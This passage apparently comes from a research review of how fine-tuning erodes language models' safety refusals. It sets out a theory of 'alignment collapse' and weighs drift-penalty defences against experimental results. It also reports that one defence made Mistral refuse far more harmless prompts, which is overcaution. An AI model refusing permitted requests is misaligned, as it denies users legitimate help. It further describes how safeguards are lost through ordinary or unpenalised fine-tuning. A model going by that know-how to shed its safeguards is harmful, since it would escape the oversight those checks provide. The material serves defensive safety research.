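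Mistral's refusal rate on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts also rose, by 53.4 points with the written answers and by 5.1 with score matching. Some of the fall in attack success therefore probably came from the model refusing more prompts of every kind. Preserving the original direction may still be useful to a provider that wants the model's behaviour to stay the same, including on harmless requests.

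### Updates that start out harmless

In a model with billions of weights, fine-tuning on a task such as maths should mostly change the weights in directions unrelated to safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if training starts this way, it may not stay that way.

They first identify a small set of sensitive directions in the weights, along which a slight change greatly alters the probabilities of safe answers. They treat training as a smooth path that always follows the downhill slope of the task loss. If $g$ is the gradient at the start and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the weights after time $t$ have moved by

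$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3)$$

Even if $g$ has no component along the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one. Movement along those directions then grows as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. Damage to safety grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

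A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a harmless weight and $y$ a sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the task loss be $-x + xy$. While $x$ is zero, changing $y$ does not affect the loss, so the first update changes only $x$. Once $x$ is positive, lowering $y$ reduces the loss, so training starts to lower $y$, which reaches −0.54 by time 1.

Updates that begin harmless can become harmful, and a defence that checks only the first update will miss the change. A drift penalty is more likely to catch it because it measures the total movement at every step. In the example, adding $4.5y^2$ to the loss keeps $y$ at about −0.10 at time 1. This works only while $y$ remains the sensitive weight. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, a penalty with a fixed reference may protect the wrong ones.

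Springer and colleagues don't prove their claim that the loss of safety is inevitable under their conditions. One condition is that $Hg$ has a substantial component along the sensitive directions, and they don't show that ordinary tasks meet it. Their lower limit on the damage also subtracts an error term of order $t^3$ from a term of order $t^4$. Early in training, when $t$ is small, the error term can be larger, which makes the limit negative, so it doesn't establish that any damage occurs. When they allow the sensitive directions to rotate, they must also assume that the rotation is weak enough. The theory assumes plain gradient descent with no penalty, whereas most of the experiments on drift use optimisers that rescale each step.

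Their experiments, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, give mixed support. LoRA training on 100 GSM8K maths problems raised Qwen's average harm rating from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama's rating barely changed on the same data, going from 1.11 to 1.10, so the damage is not inevitable in practice. The researchers also scored how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. The score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA. They don't report how damage grew during training, which the $t^4$ prediction describes.

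### Why holding a middle layer failed and holding features helped

When Lu and colleagues held the hidden state at a single layer before the last, the harmful score stayed above 50. Peng and colleagues' feature penalty, which also acts inside the network, lowered scores to between 20 and 32 without restricting the weights. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this apparent contradiction.

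The training data is probably the most important difference. A tenth of Lu and colleagues' examples were harmful, so any change that bypassed the held layer could lower the task loss. Peng and colleagues' comparison appears to use only harmless data. Losing refusals is then a side effect that does not help the model learn its task, and a fairly loose constraint may be enough to prevent it. Zhu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On harmless data, a penalty on a few inner layers restored the safety of one of their two models but barely helped the other.

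The feature penalty may also leave fewer ways for refusals to weaken while the penalty stays low. Peng and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on hidden states from several layers, so the features can reflect more than one stage of the computation. They also drew a new batch of harmful prompts at each training step, whereas Lu and colleagues used a small fixed set and constrained drift only at the last token of each prompt.

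Finally, Lu and colleagues' penalty may have been too weak at some layers to keep the states from moving, as LDIFS probably was in the test on emergent misalignment. Running the feature penalty alone on Lu and colleagues' partly harmful data, and measuring how far the features moved, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What a drift penalty leaves uncovered

A drift penalty can't protect a model with public weights from someone who trains it without the penalty. Every kind of constrained fine-tuning has this limit, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents software for comparing defences.

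The penalty also can't preserve refusals that the aligned model never had. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, safety training lowered Mistral's attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points, so the original model must have complied with at least half of the harmful requests. A penalty that prevented all drift from this model would have left it just as unsafe. Lu and colleagues state the same limit for SBR, which they designed to preserve existing safety boundaries.

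Such gaps can be hard to notice in specialised work. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts meant to elicit discriminatory lending decisions, it fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that used attributes such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Anchor prompts about bombs and burglary might have preserved the general refusals, but the original model had few refusals of unfair lending prompts to preserve.

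Many jailbreaks work on aligned models that nobody has fine-tuned, so a model with no drift would still be vulnerable to them. Peng and colleagues tested CWAC mainly on explicit harmful requests and left advanced jailbreaks and indirect requests for later work.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and some from smaller ones. Peng and colleagues note that they haven't tested larger models or other kinds of initial safety training. Larger models might have more ways around a constraint, or they might need to change less to learn a task. The existing experiments don't show which effect would matter more.

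Nearly all the results also rely on automatic scoring, which can produce very different scores for the same model. In Seth and colleagues' tests, a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, though both are standard sets of harmful requests. A provider that used only one of them could misjudge whether the model was still safe.

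Defences can also look better in the papers that introduce them than in a shared test. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, several methods that constrain fine-tuning, including Lisa and AsFT, barely improved on ordinary training and didn't transfer between model families. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison doesn't report results for SBR or ProCon, so it is unclear how well the main drift penalties would do under the same conditions.
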